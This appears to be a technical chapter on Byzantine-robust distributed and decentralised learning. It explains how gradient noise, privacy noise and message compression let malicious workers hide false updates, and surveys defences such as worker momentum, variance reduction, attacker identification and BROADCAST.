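The proofs above also rely on the range of honest values never growing and on honest agents staying together once they agree. Gradient steps break both properties. If the three agents all hold the model 6 and each takes a gradient step of size 0.1, they move apart to 5.4, 6 and 6.6, which is why they never fully agreed in the earlier example. In pure consensus, an attacker can no longer influence the result once the honest range has shrunk to a point, but in learning the agents' different objectives prevent this shrinkage, so an attacker can send a false value inside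 the range in every round.

Using delays to deceive honest agents also works in learning, because it depends only on how agents receive messages. A malicious agent that alternates between two models can appear to hold one to some neighbours and the other to the rest, whether or not the honest agents also follow gradients. However, the graph conditions alone no longer guarantee a good result. They still ensure that some honest agent is influenced by the other group, but whether the agents end up close together also depends on how far each gradient step moves them apart.

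## Gradient noise as cover for an attacker

Even when all honest agents have the same data, gradient noise makes their messages differ throughout training. This noise reduces accuracy even without an attacker, and it also makes an attacker's false messages look normal.

### The noise floor

Suppose a single agent trains alone on the loss from the earlier example, half the squared distance between its model and a target of 6. Each step multiplies its distance from the target by $1-\eta$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and adds fresh noise with standard deviation $\eta\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the gradient noise. The two effects balance when the variance of the model is

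$$\frac{\eta\,\sigma^2}{2-\eta}$$

With a step size of 0.1 and $\sigma=3$, the model fluctuates around the target with a standard deviation of about 0.69, the noise floor, however long training lasts. A step size of 0.01 lowers the floor to 0.21, but the agent then needs about ten times as many rounds to get close to the target. Steps that shrink over time remove the floor but slow down the later part of training.

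Cooperation lowers the floor because the agents' independent noise partly cancels. With $n$ honest agents and a doubly stochastic mixing matrix, the variance of the network mean is the expression above divided by $n$. The standard deviation falls to 0.40 for three agents and to 0.07 for a hundred. Averaging a gradient over $b$ data points likewise reduces its variance to $\sigma^2/b$, but takes $b$ times as much computation.

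This cancellation relies on averaging, and robust rules don't simply average. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) gives an example in which every honest gradient is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true gradient is 0, but the median of an odd number of such values is +1 or −1, no matter how many agents take part. Lopsided noise causes a similar error. One distribution with a long upper tail has a mean of 1.5 but a median of 1.26.

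They also trained a digit classifier on 16 machines with no attacker, using data in which each digit was half as common as the one before. The median and the geometric median reached only 75 per cent accuracy, which is the share of the data made up by the two most common digits. These rules had discarded the gradients of the rare digits as outliers. The trimmed mean and a clipping rule were not limited to this accuracy.

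### Hiding inside the honest spread

Suppose 25 agents send gradients to a server that takes the median. Five of them are Byzantine, and the values from the other 20 follow a normal distribution around the true gradient with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the five collude to send values somewhat below the true gradient, the median falls to about $0.32\sigma$ below it. More than a third of honest values are even lower, so a test that checks each message separately would have to reject many honest agents to catch the attackers.

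With $\sigma=3$, the median is wrong by about 0.96 in the same direction every round. The model stops moving where the honest gradient cancels this error, at 6.96 instead of 6. A smaller step size lowers the noise floor but leaves this error unchanged. The attackers' shift adds up over the rounds because, unlike honest noise, it does not average out. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) demonstrated the principle. When Karimireddy and colleagues ran this attack on an image classifier, accuracy dropped significantly under every memoryless rule they tested, including their own.

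If there were no noise and all agents had the same data, the 20 honest agents would send identical values. The median would return that value, and the attack would have no effect. The interaction effect therefore accounts for all the damage in this example. Rounding and noisy payoffs in games can provide similar cover by widening the spread of honest values.

A better rule for combining one round's messages can't solve the problem. Suppose that in every round about a tenth of the messages have the value 9.5 and the rest have the value 0. This could happen because a tenth of the agents are lying and the true gradient is 0, or because every agent is honest, the noise is skewed and the true gradient is 0.95. The standard deviation of the honest messages is below 3 in both cases. A rule that uses only the values can't distinguish the two cases, so its error must be at least 0.47 in one of them.

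Karimireddy and colleagues proved a general version of this limit. It covers every method whose result would stay the same if someone shuffled each round's messages among the senders, which includes the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median. If $\delta$ is the fraction of Byzantine agents and $\mu$ the smallest curvature of the loss, there are problems on which the final loss exceeds the minimum by at least the order of

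$$\frac{\delta\,\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

More rounds don't reduce this error. The attacker and noise terms are multiplied, so the error is zero if either is absent. This is a lower bound, unlike the upper bound for ClippedGossip in the first section, so the interaction between attackers and noise is real and not a by-product of a loose proof.

The limit no longer applies if the method records which agent sent each value. This is because the value 9.5 comes from different agents in each round if everyone is honest, but keeps coming from the same ones if a tenth of the agents are lying.

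### Worker momentum

Karimireddy and colleagues use this difference through worker momentum. Instead of its latest gradient $g_i^t$, each agent sends a running average of its gradients,

$$m_i^t=(1-\beta)\,g_i^t+\beta\,m_i^{t-1}$$

where $\beta$ sets the length of the memory, roughly $1/(1-\beta)$ rounds. Independent noise partly cancels in this average, and its variance falls by a factor of $(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)$. With $\beta=0.9$, the honest standard deviation falls to about 0.23 of its former size, and with 0.99 to about 0.07. A shift that stays the same in every round does not cancel at all.

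Attackers who keep using the old shift now stand out. If they instead stay within the narrower honest spread, they can move the median by only 0.22 in the example with 25 agents, down from 0.96. The noise floor hardly changes, because each gradient still affects the model with its full weight, but over several rounds.

Momentum also has a cost. The running average contains gradients from earlier models, so the model must move slowly enough for them to remain useful. The proof accordingly uses smaller steps and longer memory as training gets longer or the share of attackers grows. For a server that uses a suitable robust rule, Karimireddy and colleagues showed that the average squared gradient over $T$ rounds is at most of the order

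$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(\frac1n+\delta\right)}$$

if all honest agents draw from the same data. This goes to zero as training continues, which a median without memory can't guarantee. The attackers still slow training down. With 25 agents, of whom five are Byzantine, the bracket rises from 0.04 to 0.24, so the same guarantee takes six times as many rounds. Adding more agents doesn't help much if the share of attackers stays the same, because only the first term shrinks.

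The guarantee requires a rule whose error in one round is at most a constant times $\delta$ times the honest spread. Karimireddy and colleagues proved this for their clipping rule, which starts from the previous round's result and limits how far each message can move it. The proof covers only up to 10 per cent attackers and has a constant of 4,000, so it gives little indication of the accuracy to expect in practice.

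Their tests went well beyond that limit. They trained an image classifier on 25 machines, of which 5 or, for one attack, 11 were Byzantine. Momentum generally improved every rule they tried, most clearly against attacks that hide in the noise. Clipping with momentum performed almost as well as training without attackers. They repeated each experiment at least twice, which is too few to read much into small differences between rules.

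### Correcting each gradient with stored ones

Variance reduction removes the noise before an agent sends anything. In one such method, SAGA, each agent keeps a table with the last gradient it computed for each of its data points. In every round, it picks a point at random, computes a new gradient for it, subtracts the point's stored gradient, and adds the table's average.

Suppose an agent has two data points, 2 and 10, so its target is 6. Its model is now 5, which makes the full gradient −1. The agent last used the point 2 when its model was 4 and the point 10 when its model was 3, so the stored gradients are 2 and −7, which average −2.5.

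| Point picked | New gradient | Stored gradient | Corrected gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 − 2 − 2.5 = −1.5 |
| 10 | −5 | −7 | −5 + 7 − 2.5 = −0.5 |

The correction reduces the gradient's error from 4 to 0.5 in either direction around the true value of −1, and the average is still correct. As the model converges, the stored gradients approach the new ones and the noise disappears. But the table takes up a lot of memory. A related method, LSVRG, stores one older model and the full gradient at that model, and refreshes both at random intervals. It needs no table but takes about twice as much computation.

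Wu, Ling and colleagues (2019), in *Federated Variance-Reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent with Robustness to Byzantine Attacks*, combined SAGA with a server that takes the geometric median. They bound the squared error of the geometric median by the average noise variance plus the heterogeneity, both multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{2-2\delta}{1-2\delta}\right)^2$$

This factor is about 7 with 20 per cent attackers and 36 with 40 per cent, so the bound allows the same noise to do about five times as much harm at the higher share. SAGA can reduce the noise in this bound, but not the heterogeneity.

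Without a server, honest agents compute gradients at different models, which makes their messages differ even more. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Stochastic Gradient Noise-Independent Learning Error* (Peng, Li and Ling, 2023) addresses this case with a method in which each neighbour pulls every parameter of an agent's model towards its own value with a fixed strength $\kappa$, no matter how far apart the two values are.

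With plain noisy gradients and a constant step size, the bound on the final squared error has one term from the attack and another from the gradient noise. Using SAGA or LSVRG removes the noise term. The gap between the current and final error then shrinks by at least a fixed percentage each round. Earlier methods could achieve either this speed or a low final error, but not both.

In that bound, the two terms are added, not multiplied, so a Byzantine neighbour's influence stays at $\kappa$ even when noise spreads the honest messages more widely. Under the median, however, the attacker's influence grows with that spread. Whether noise strengthens an attack therefore depends partly on the aggregation rule.

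Peng and colleagues tested their method on a network of 100 agents, 20 of them Byzantine, in which each pair was linked with probability one half. The agents learned to recognise digits or items of clothing. Plain averaging failed under attack, and the variance-reduced methods were faster and more accurate than the other robust methods. This advantage was larger for clothing, where the gradients were noisier.

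When all agents had similar data, though, the attackers sent either large random numbers or their own models multiplied by −4. Neither attack is designed to hide in the noise, so these experiments mainly show a lower noise floor. Peng and colleagues also used a different $\kappa$ for each attack, 0.005 for the random numbers and 0.0001 for the multiplied models. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect couldn't choose $\kappa$ this way.

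### Attackers who change identity

Momentum and the other defences that track senders assume the same agents remain Byzantine throughout. Karimireddy and colleagues note that their lower bound applies to all methods if the attackers can change every round. The value 9.5 would then come from different agents each time, even under attack.

*Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (Dorfman, Yehya and Levy, 2024) shows that much rarer changes in which workers are Byzantine are enough to defeat momentum. In its example, only one of three workers is Byzantine at any time, and the role passes to the next worker after a third of the momentum's memory length. With $\beta=0.99$, the memory is about 100 rounds, so the role changes about every 33 rounds.

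When a worker becomes honest again, its running average still contains the earlier false gradients. Their effect fades only to about half by the worker's next turn, so after the first cycle all three running averages contain at least 48 per cent of the intended shift. The server has no clean message to choose, so no aggregation rule can help, and the attacker can make the shift as large as it likes. The example assumes that a worker keeps its running average when it becomes honest again. This fits a worker with intermittently corrupted data, since nothing would prompt it to reset the average. Stored momentum can cause a similar problem when a server keeps using the last message of an absent agent.

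Dorfman and colleagues tried this on a simple two-parameter problem for 3,000 rounds. With $\beta=0.995$, the identity of the attackers changed only 45 times, but the error still stopped falling too early, and its final value grew with the strength of the attack. When the same worker was Byzantine throughout, a stronger attack did not increase the final error.

A defender could avoid long memory by computing very accurate gradients within each round. By the estimate of Dorfman and colleagues, this takes a sample about as large as the number of rounds. For 10,000 rounds, that would mean about 100 million gradients per worker. Their own method, DynaBRO, gets a similar benefit from occasional large samples:

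1. The server draws a random level $J$, which is 1 with probability one half, 2 with probability one quarter, and so on.
2. Each worker computes $2^J$ gradients at the current model.
3. The server applies a robust rule three times: to the workers' single gradients, to their averages over half the sample, and to their averages over the whole sample.
4. It takes the first result and adds the difference between the third and the second, multiplied by $2^J$.

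The multiplier exactly offsets the rarity of large samples, so on average the result has almost the same small bias as if every worker had computed a huge sample each time. Each worker is expected to compute on the order of 130,000 gradients over 10,000 rounds. A worker's past behaviour no longer matters once the round is over.

An attacker can still become active in the middle of a round and corrupt part of a sample, so the server drops the added difference if it is larger than honest noise could produce. With this filter, DynaBRO converges at nearly the same rate as with fixed attackers, provided that the noise has a strict upper limit and the number of rounds with such changes is at most of order $\sqrt{T}$.

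In a test on handwritten digits, Dorfman and colleagues made 8 of 17 workers Byzantine and changed which ones at regular intervals. Momentum with $\beta=0.99$ failed when the attackers changed every 100 rounds, whereas momentum with $\beta=0.9$ still worked when they changed every 20. DynaBRO's accuracy stayed stable at every interval tested, with the same total number of gradients. On a harder image task, momentum with $\beta=0.9$ did slightly better than DynaBRO when there were few attackers, but much worse when there were many. All these runs left out the filter, so they don't test its protection against changes within a round.

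A defender who gives momentum a longer memory leaves attackers less gradient noise to hide in, but a recovered worker then takes longer to become useful.

### Noise added for privacy

Gradients can reveal the data behind them. To prevent this, agents can add random noise to what they send, which gives an attacker more cover. The usual standard is differential privacy, under which changing one data point must hardly change the probability of any message. Formally, if $M$ is the randomised procedure that produces an agent's message, then for any two samples $\xi$ and $\xi'$ that differ in one data point and any set of messages $O$,

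$$P[M(\xi)\in O]\le e^{\epsilon}\,P[M(\xi')\in O]+\nu$$

Smaller values of $\epsilon$ and $\nu$ mean more privacy. Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, studied a server that aggregates correctly but may try to learn about the workers' data. Each honest worker limits the length of its gradient to $G$, averages over $b$ data points and adds normally distributed noise to every parameter, with a standard deviation of

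$$s=\frac{2G\sqrt{2\log(1.25/\nu)}}{b\,\epsilon}$$

If the model has $d$ parameters, the noise vector has a typical length of $s\sqrt d$. The gradient is never longer than $G$, whatever $d$ is, so in a large model the noise is much longer than the gradient. Averaging over many honest workers cancels much of this noise, but a robust rule must compare messages by their distances from one another, and in a large model those distances are almost entirely noise.

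The standard proofs of robustness require the standard deviation of the honest gradients to be at most a certain multiple of the true gradient's length. For the MDA rule, which averages the $n-f$ gradients that lie closest together, this multiple is $(n-f)/(\sqrt8 f)$, where $n$ is the total number of workers and $f$ is the number of attackers. Meeting this condition requires either a sample size that grows like $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the gradient's dimension, or a smaller tolerated fraction of attackers.

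Guerraoui and colleagues say that ResNet-50, an image model with 25.6 million parameters, needs a sample of more than 5,000 data points. That figure is roughly $\sqrt d$ and leaves out the constants. With 5 attackers among 11 workers, $\epsilon=0.5$ and $\nu=10^{-6}$, the full condition requires about 250,000 data points per worker in each round. Even a model with 69 parameters needs 415. The condition is sufficient but not known to be necessary, so the proof does not cover smaller samples, though failure is not certain with them.

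They also proved that, for losses with a minimum curvature, the final error can grow in proportion to $d$. Their lower bound assumes a perfect rule that always returns an honest worker's noisy gradient, so it measures only the error caused by the privacy noise and doesn't show that the noise strengthens an attack.

Guerraoui and colleagues tested this more directly by training a 69-parameter model to recognise phishing websites, with 5 attackers among 11 workers. The attackers used two methods that keep false gradients close to honest ones. For each sample size, the researchers ran all four combinations of noise and attack five times each.

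| Data points per gradient | Privacy noise only | Attack only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Harmed | Harmed | Harmed |
| 50 | Almost unaffected | Almost unaffected | Noticeably worse |
| 500 | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |

With 50 data points, the interaction effect is clearly positive. Larger samples remove it because they reduce the sampling noise and the privacy noise required. The size of the effect is less certain because the runs with an attacker used MDA, while the runs without one used plain averaging. MDA may do worse with noisy gradients even when nobody attacks. A fifth run, with MDA and noise but no attack, would separate the effect of MDA from that of the attack.

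In a decentralised network, every neighbour may be curious. Ye, Zhu and Ling (2023), in *On the Tradeoff between Privacy Preservation and Byzantine-Robustness in Decentralized Learning*, have each honest agent take a gradient step, add noise to its model and send the result to its neighbours. They describe the robust rule by how closely it imitates a weighted average of the honest models. If $\hat x_i$ is this average for agent $i$, the rule's result $A_i$ must satisfy

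$$\|A_i-\hat x_i\|\le\rho\,\max_j\|\tilde x_j-\hat x_i\|$$

where $\tilde x_j$ are the noisy models of the agent and its honest neighbours. The contraction constant $\rho$ measures how much influence the attackers keep, and it is zero for a rule that ignores them completely.

The inequality shows how privacy noise can increase the error an attacker causes. In the first section, the honest values 8, 10, 11 and 13 had a mean of 10.5, and an attacker moved the trimmed mean to 11.33. That error of 0.83 is one third of the largest honest distance from the mean, 2.5. If privacy noise doubles all the honest distances, the same attack on the same rule causes an error of 1.67.

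A second effect comes from the honest weights. Under a robust rule, some honest agents usually end up with more total weight than others. If $W$ is the matrix of these weights and $R$ the number of honest agents, Ye and colleagues measure the imbalance by

$$\chi^2=\frac1R\,\|W^\top\mathbf 1-\mathbf 1\|^2$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. This is zero if $W$ is doubly stochastic. Otherwise, mixing shifts the honest mean: independent noise of variance $s^2$ in each model gives the shift a variance of $\chi^2s^2/R$ per parameter. Ye and colleagues conclude that privacy noise worsens the error caused by defending against attackers, and they report that their experiments agree. They recommend rules with a small $\rho$ and little imbalance. SAGA can't help here, because the agents add privacy noise after correcting their gradients.

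### Finding the attackers and cutting them off

A more ambitious defence is to identify the attackers and then ignore them. In *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) claim that this lets a decentralised network learn as fast as it would without the attackers. The agents first train with an existing robust method until the honest models are close together. Each agent then tests its neighbours and cuts the incoming links from those that look Byzantine. After that, the agents train normally on the remaining network.

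For the test, each agent splits a reserved part of its data into two random halves, computes a gradient on each half and sends both gradients to its neighbours. The noise in the two gradients is independent, so an honest neighbour's gradients may deviate in opposite directions, while those of a neighbour with different data tend to deviate in the same direction. Tests of this family often multiply the two deviations. For honest neighbours, the product is about as likely to be negative as positive, so the agent can use the number of strongly negative products to estimate how many of the strongly positive ones are false alarms. It can then set its threshold without knowing the exact distribution of the noise.

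Large samples also reveal small shifts. If the noise in one data point has standard deviation $\sigma$, an average over 200 points has a standard error of about $0.07\sigma$. A shift of $0.32\sigma$, too small to detect in a single gradient, is more than four times that standard error.

Zhang and colleagues prove that their test limits the expected share of honest agents among those it flags and finds the attackers with high probability. They also prove that the remaining honest agents can still reach one another. Training then converges at a rate of order $1/\sqrt{m_gK}$, where $m_g$ is the number of honest agents and $K$ the number of rounds. With 20 attackers among 100 agents, the bracketed term in Karimireddy and colleagues' rate is 0.21, while the corresponding term in Zhang and colleagues' rate is 1/80, or 0.0125. If the constants were equal, training with identification would need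 about 17 times fewer rounds. The comparison is rough, because Karimireddy and colleagues' momentum result applies to training with a server. Their method also reaches zero error in the long run, so the main gain from identification is speed.

The proof assumes that all honest agents draw their data from the same distribution and that each Byzantine agent draws from a different one. It also assumes that the attackers are a minority and the honest agents form a connected network. Zhang and colleagues report that their experiments confirm that identification is accurate and learning improves.

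The test's weakness is that it happens only once. An attacker who behaves honestly until the test ends would keep its links, and the agents would then average its messages without a robust rule. The assumption about the attackers' data excludes this case, but a real attacker doesn't have to satisfy it. Repeating the test would help against late attackers, but each test needs fresh data or must account for the attackers having seen the results from the old data.

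### What remains when honest agents have different data

Neither momentum nor variance reduction removes the differences between agents that come from heterogeneous data. A statistical test may flag an honest agent with unusual data as an attacker.

Suppose four agents compute their gradients without any noise, and their messages correspond to the targets 0, 6, 12 and 12. One agent is Byzantine. If it is one of the agents reporting 12, the honest targets are 0, 6 and 12, and the best shared model is 6. If it is the agent reporting 0, the best model is 10. The messages are the same in both cases in every round, so any method must be wrong by at least 2 in one of them. More data and longer memory don't help, because each agent's messages are consistent with honest behaviour.

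In Peng and colleagues' method, this error comes from the pull between neighbours. The pull $\kappa$ must be strong enough to hold agents with different data together, and their proof sets a minimum that grows with the honest gradients at the best shared model. For the three agents in a line, those gradients are 6, 0 and −6, and the minimum is about 10.4. Each Byzantine neighbour can then pull with the same strength of 10.4. If $b_i$ is the number of Byzantine neighbours of honest agent $i$, the final squared error can be of the order

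$$\kappa^2 d\sum_i b_i^2$$

where $d$ is again the number of parameters. Peng and colleagues proved that no method based on this kind of pull can guarantee a smaller order of error, with or without noise.

In practice, the harm from heterogeneity depends on the rule. In another of their experiments, each agent had images of only one digit, and the attackers all copied the model of a single honest agent. The attackers held all the images of two digits, so the honest agents could reach at most 80 per cent accuracy. The methods based on a fixed pull came close to that limit, while the two based on the trimmed mean failed.

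## Compressed messages under attack

Agents compress their messages to save bandwidth. The resulting errors make malicious messages harder to tell from honest ones, much as gradient noise does, but a restrictive message format can also limit what an attacker can send.

### Unbiased and biased compressors

An unbiased compressor $Q$ is random and correct on average. For some constant $\omega\ge0$ and every vector $x$,

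$$\mathbb E[Q(x)]=x,\qquad \mathbb E\|Q(x)-x\|^2\le\omega\|x\|^2$$

Random rounding, which made integer-valued consensus possible, is unbiased. So is random sparsification, which keeps $k$ of a vector's $d$ entries at random and multiplies them by $d/k$, so that $\omega=d/k-1$. If an agent may send only one entry of the gradient (6, 2, −1, 1), it sends (24, 0, 0, 0), (0, 8, 0, 0), (0, 0, −4, 0) or (0, 0, 0, 4), each with probability one quarter. These average to the true gradient, but the mean squared error is 126, three times the gradient's squared length of 42.

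A biased compressor $C$ may be wrong on average. The usual requirement is that it is contractive, meaning that for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

$$\mathbb E\|C(x)-x\|^2\le(1-\alpha)\|x\|^2$$

Top-$k$ sparsification keeps the $k$ largest entries unchanged and satisfies this with $\alpha=k/d$. In the example it sends (6, 0, 0, 0), with a squared error of only 6. But if the gradient doesn't change, it leaves out the same entries every time.

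### Convergence without attackers

Averaging over agents and rounds cancels unbiased errors. Zhu and Ling (2021) proved in *BROADCAST* that when a server averages compressed gradients, compression need not raise the final error if the server divides its largest permitted step size by $1+\omega$. Keeping a tenth of the entries gives $\omega=9$, so the steps become ten times smaller, which slows training.

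Biased compression errors don't cancel when messages are averaged. Suppose two agents have the gradients (2.5, 1) and (−2.5, 1), whose mean is (0, 1). With top-1 sparsification they send (2.5, 0) and (−2.5, 0), which average to zero, so the model never changes.

Error feedback solves this by having each agent save what it left out and add it to its next gradient. In the example, the second entry of what each agent has saved is 1 after round one and 2 after round two. In round three their vectors are (2.5, 3) and (−2.5, 3), so both send (0, 3). Over the three rounds, the means of the messages the server receives add up to exactly three times the true mean.

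Another remedy is to compress differences. An agent and the server hold the same reference vector $h$, the agent sends $Q(g-h)$ instead of $Q(g)$, and both use the message to move $h$ towards $g$. This matters when agents have different data, because their individual gradients don't vanish at the best shared model. For the three agents in a line, these gradients are 6, 0 and −6. Compressing the 6 directly leaves an error variance of up to $36\omega$ however long training runs, whereas $g-h$ shrinks to zero, and so does its compression error.

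Without a server, agents usually exchange models, which are also far from zero when training ends. *Communication Compression for Decentralized Training* (2018) therefore quantises the difference between an agent's last two models, or an extrapolation from them. Choco-gossip, a later method for averaging with compressed messages, shrinks the error by a given factor in a number of rounds of order $1/\alpha$ divided by the square of the spectral gap, according to *Optimal Regret for Communication-Efficient Decentralized Online Learning* (2026). Uncompressed averaging needs on the order of one over the gap, so the Choco-gossip bound is especially high for sparse networks. The method of Kovalev, Koloskova and colleagues in *A Linearly Convergent Algorithm for Decentralized Optimization* (2020) needs no extra rounds, up to a degree of compression that depends on the losses and the network.

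### How compression gives attackers cover

Suppose 25 agents all have a noise-free gradient of 0.4, and a server takes the median of their messages. Under random rounding, each honest agent sends 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. In the runs with an attack, five of the agents always send 0. The table gives the server's average result.

| Messages | No attack | Five attackers | Cost of the attack |
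|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Randomly rounded | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.13 |

The interaction effect is 0.13, because the attackers have no effect while the honest messages are identical. A larger loss, 0.25, occurs without any attacker, because random rounding is correct only on average and the median doesn't average out the rounding errors.

Zhu and Ling's theory has the same two parts. If the server takes the geometric median of directly compressed gradients, their bound on the final squared error is

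$$\frac{4}{\mu^2}\left(\frac{2-2\delta}{1-2\delta}\right)^2\left(\zeta^2+\sigma^2+\omega G^2\right)$$

where $\delta$ is the share of attackers, $\mu$ the smallest curvature of the loss, $\zeta^2$ the heterogeneity, $\sigma^2$ the gradient noise and $G^2$ a limit on the mean squared length of the gradients. Neither $\zeta^2$ nor $\sigma^2$ can exceed $G^2$, so keeping only a tenth of the entries makes this bound at least five times larger. Smaller steps don't help.

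Zhu and Ling compare this with plain averaging without attackers and conclude that attacks amplify the compression noise. But the two cases differ in the aggregation rule as well as in the presence of attackers. With the geometric median, the squared factor is 4 without attackers and about 11 when 20 of 70 workers are attackers. By this bound, about a third of the harm from compression comes from the rule and the rest from its interaction with the attack.

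### BROADCAST

Zhu and Ling's own algorithm, BROADCAST, reduces both the gradient noise and the compression noise before the server takes the geometric median. One round works as follows:

1. The server sends the current model to all workers.
2. Each honest worker computes a gradient on one data point and corrects it with its stored gradients, using the variance-reduction method SAGA.
3. It subtracts its reference vector $h_i$, compresses the difference and sends it.
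4. The server adds its own copy of $h_i$ to each message, takes the geometric median of the results and updates the model.
5. The worker and the server both add a fixed fraction of the compressed difference to $h_i$.

If the server computes the median exactly, the bound on the final squared error becomes

$$\frac{140}{17\mu^2}\left(\frac{2-2\delta}{1-2\delta}\right)^2(1+6\omega)\,\zeta^2$$

Gradient noise no longer contributes to the error, and compression now only multiplies the heterogeneity. The error therefore goes to zero if all workers have the same data. Zhu and Ling describe this as compression "for free", but the proof requires $\omega$ to be tiny. Even with no attackers and the easiest loss, which has the same curvature in every direction, the proof allows $\omega$ to be at most 1/224, so random sparsification would have to keep 99.6 per cent of the entries.

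The experiments kept only 10 per cent of each message. In one set, 50 honest and 20 Byzantine workers trained a simple classifier on two datasets. The attackers sent random vectors, the honest mean multiplied by −3, or vectors chosen to cancel the honest sum. When messages were compressed directly, the geometric median did worse against random vectors than it did without compression, and it had large errors against the other two attacks, even when workers used SAGA. BROADCAST withstood all three attacks as well as the geometric median did with uncompressed SAGA. The method works far outside the range its proof covers, at least against these attacks, none of which was designed to keep the malicious vectors within the spread of the honest ones.

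Zhu and Ling also tested a filter that discards the messages with the largest norms and averages the rest. It removed the random vectors but not all the messages from the other two attacks. In a test on handwritten digits with 180 honest workers and 20 attackers, its accuracy was about 8 percentage points below BROADCAST's when the attackers reversed the honest gradient.

### Byz-VR-MARINA

Gorbunov, Horváth and colleagues (2022), in *Variance Reduction Is an Antidote to Byzantine Workers*, removed the requirement that compression be almost exact. Their algorithm, Byz-VR-MARINA, needs neither a table of gradients nor a reference vector for each worker:

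1. The server sends its latest gradient estimate to the workers and tells them whether this is a full round, which happens with a small probability $p$.
2. All workers use the estimate to update their copies of the model.
3. In a full round, each honest worker sends its full gradient, uncompressed.
4. In any other round, it measures on a small sample how its gradient changed between the old model and the new one, then compresses and sends only this change. The server adds its last estimate to each change.
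5. The server applies a robust rule to the resulting vectors to get its next estimate.

In the example with targets 0, 6 and 12, moving the model from 6 to 5.9 changes all three gradients by −0.1. The workers therefore all compress the same small number, and the error variance is at most $0.01\omega$ instead of up to $36\omega$.

After $K$ further rounds, the average squared gradient is at most

$$\frac{2\Phi_0}{\eta(K+1)}+\frac{24\,c\,\delta\,\zeta^2}{p}$$

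where $\Phi_0$ measures the distance from the lowest loss at the start, $\eta$ is the step size and $c$ is a constant of the robust rule. Compression has two effects on this bound. It reduces the permitted step size, and it calls for a smaller $p$, since frequent full rounds would use up the bandwidth saved. Gorbunov and colleagues recommend a $p$ of at most $1/(1+\omega)$. When workers keep a tenth of the entries, $p$ is then at most 0.1, and the second term is at least $240c\delta\zeta^2$. A known lower bound for all methods is of order $\delta\zeta^2$, so the factor $1/p$ could be a weakness of the proof.

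Compression also slows learning more when there are attackers. If $p = 1/(1+\omega)$, the bound on the number of rounds has a part that remains without attackers, which grows like $1+\omega$, and a part due to attackers, which grows like $(1+\omega)^{3/2}$. Keeping a tenth of the entries multiplies the first part by 10 and the second by about 32.

Gorbunov and colleagues tested all four combinations of compression and attack with the same aggregation rules. Four honest workers and one Byzantine worker had access to the same data, and the compressed runs kept a tenth of the entries. The attacks included false labels, reversed gradients and small shifts within the honest spread. Byz-VR-MARINA kept reducing its gap to the lowest loss by a steady percentage, whereas the competing methods didn't. When the data are identical, the theory predicts no lasting error in any of the four cases, so compression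 and attack should not interact in their effect on the final loss. They may still interact to slow convergence, but the paper shows its speed only as curves, without numbers.

### Error feedback with robust rules

Byz-VR-MARINA still occasionally needs full, uncompressed gradients. *Communication Compression for Byzantine Robust Learning* (2023) introduced two successors, Byz-DASHA-PAGE for unbiased compressors and Byz-EF21 for biased ones. Li, Liu and Yi (2026), in *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum*, extended Byz-EF21 to noisy gradients from small samples with an algorithm called Byz-DM21. In Byz-DM21, each honest worker keeps a running average of its gradients and a second running average of the first. The worker and the server each keep an identical copy of what the server has received from that worker so far. The worker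 compresses the difference between its second average and this copy and sends the result to the server. Both then add the message to their copies, and the server applies a robust rule to its copies for all the workers.

Averaging twice removes about half the noise that a single average with a long memory leaves. To compare the methods, Li and colleagues describe a robust rule by a constant $\kappa$, such that the rule's squared error is at most $\kappa$ times the variance of the honest messages. The lasting errors in the table hold when the heterogeneity is at most $\zeta^2$.

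| Method | Compressor | What honest workers compress | Order of the lasting error |
|---|---|---|---|
| BROADCAST | Unbiased | Gradient minus a reference vector | $\kappa(1+\omega)\zeta^2$ |
| Byz-VR-MARINA | Unbiased | Change in the gradient | $\kappa\zeta^2/p$ |
| Byz-DASHA-PAGE | Unbiased | Change in the gradient, corrected for past errors | $\kappa\zeta^2$ |
| Byz-EF21 | Biased | Gradient minus the server's copy | $(\kappa+\sqrt\kappa)\zeta^2$ |
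| Byz-DM21 | Biased | Twice-averaged gradient minus the server's copy | $\kappa\zeta^2$ |

In the last three methods, compression no longer affects the lasting error, but it still affects speed. With full gradients, the number of rounds in the bound for Byz-DM21 is proportional to $\sqrt{1+\kappa}/\alpha$. With 20 attackers among 100 workers, the best possible rule has a $\kappa$ of one third, so the attackers add about 15 per cent to the number of rounds. Keeping a tenth of the entries multiplies both the total number of rounds and the number added by the attackers by ten. The interaction between compression and attack is therefore positive when measured as a difference in rounds, but absent when measured as a ratio.

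Tampering with one message can leave a lasting error in the server's stored copy. If a man in the middle adds 100 to a message, the server's copy becomes 100 too high, while the worker's own copy remains correct. All later differences start from the worker's copy, so the error stays even if no other message is altered. A robust rule would then treat an honest worker as an outlier for the rest of training. In Byz-VR-MARINA, workers have no individual copies, so a single altered message directly affects only one round's aggregation.

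### Majority vote with signs

In sign descent with majority vote, which Bernstein and colleagues proposed in 2018, each worker sends only the sign of each entry of its gradient. The server then moves each parameter a fixed distance against the majority sign. Each worker sends one bit per parameter, and a false value counts as one vote, however large it is.

The server also ignores the size of honest values. If three honest workers have the gradients +4, −1 and −1, the mean is about +0.67, but the majority is negative, so the server moves the model in the wrong direction even without an attack. With the squared-distance loss and a model at 0, these gradients correspond to the targets −4, 1 and 1. Voting leads to their median, 1, whereas the best shared model is about −0.67.

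Skewed noise can make the majority vote wrong, just as it can bias the median, even if all workers have the same data. Adding more workers then makes a wrong majority more likely.

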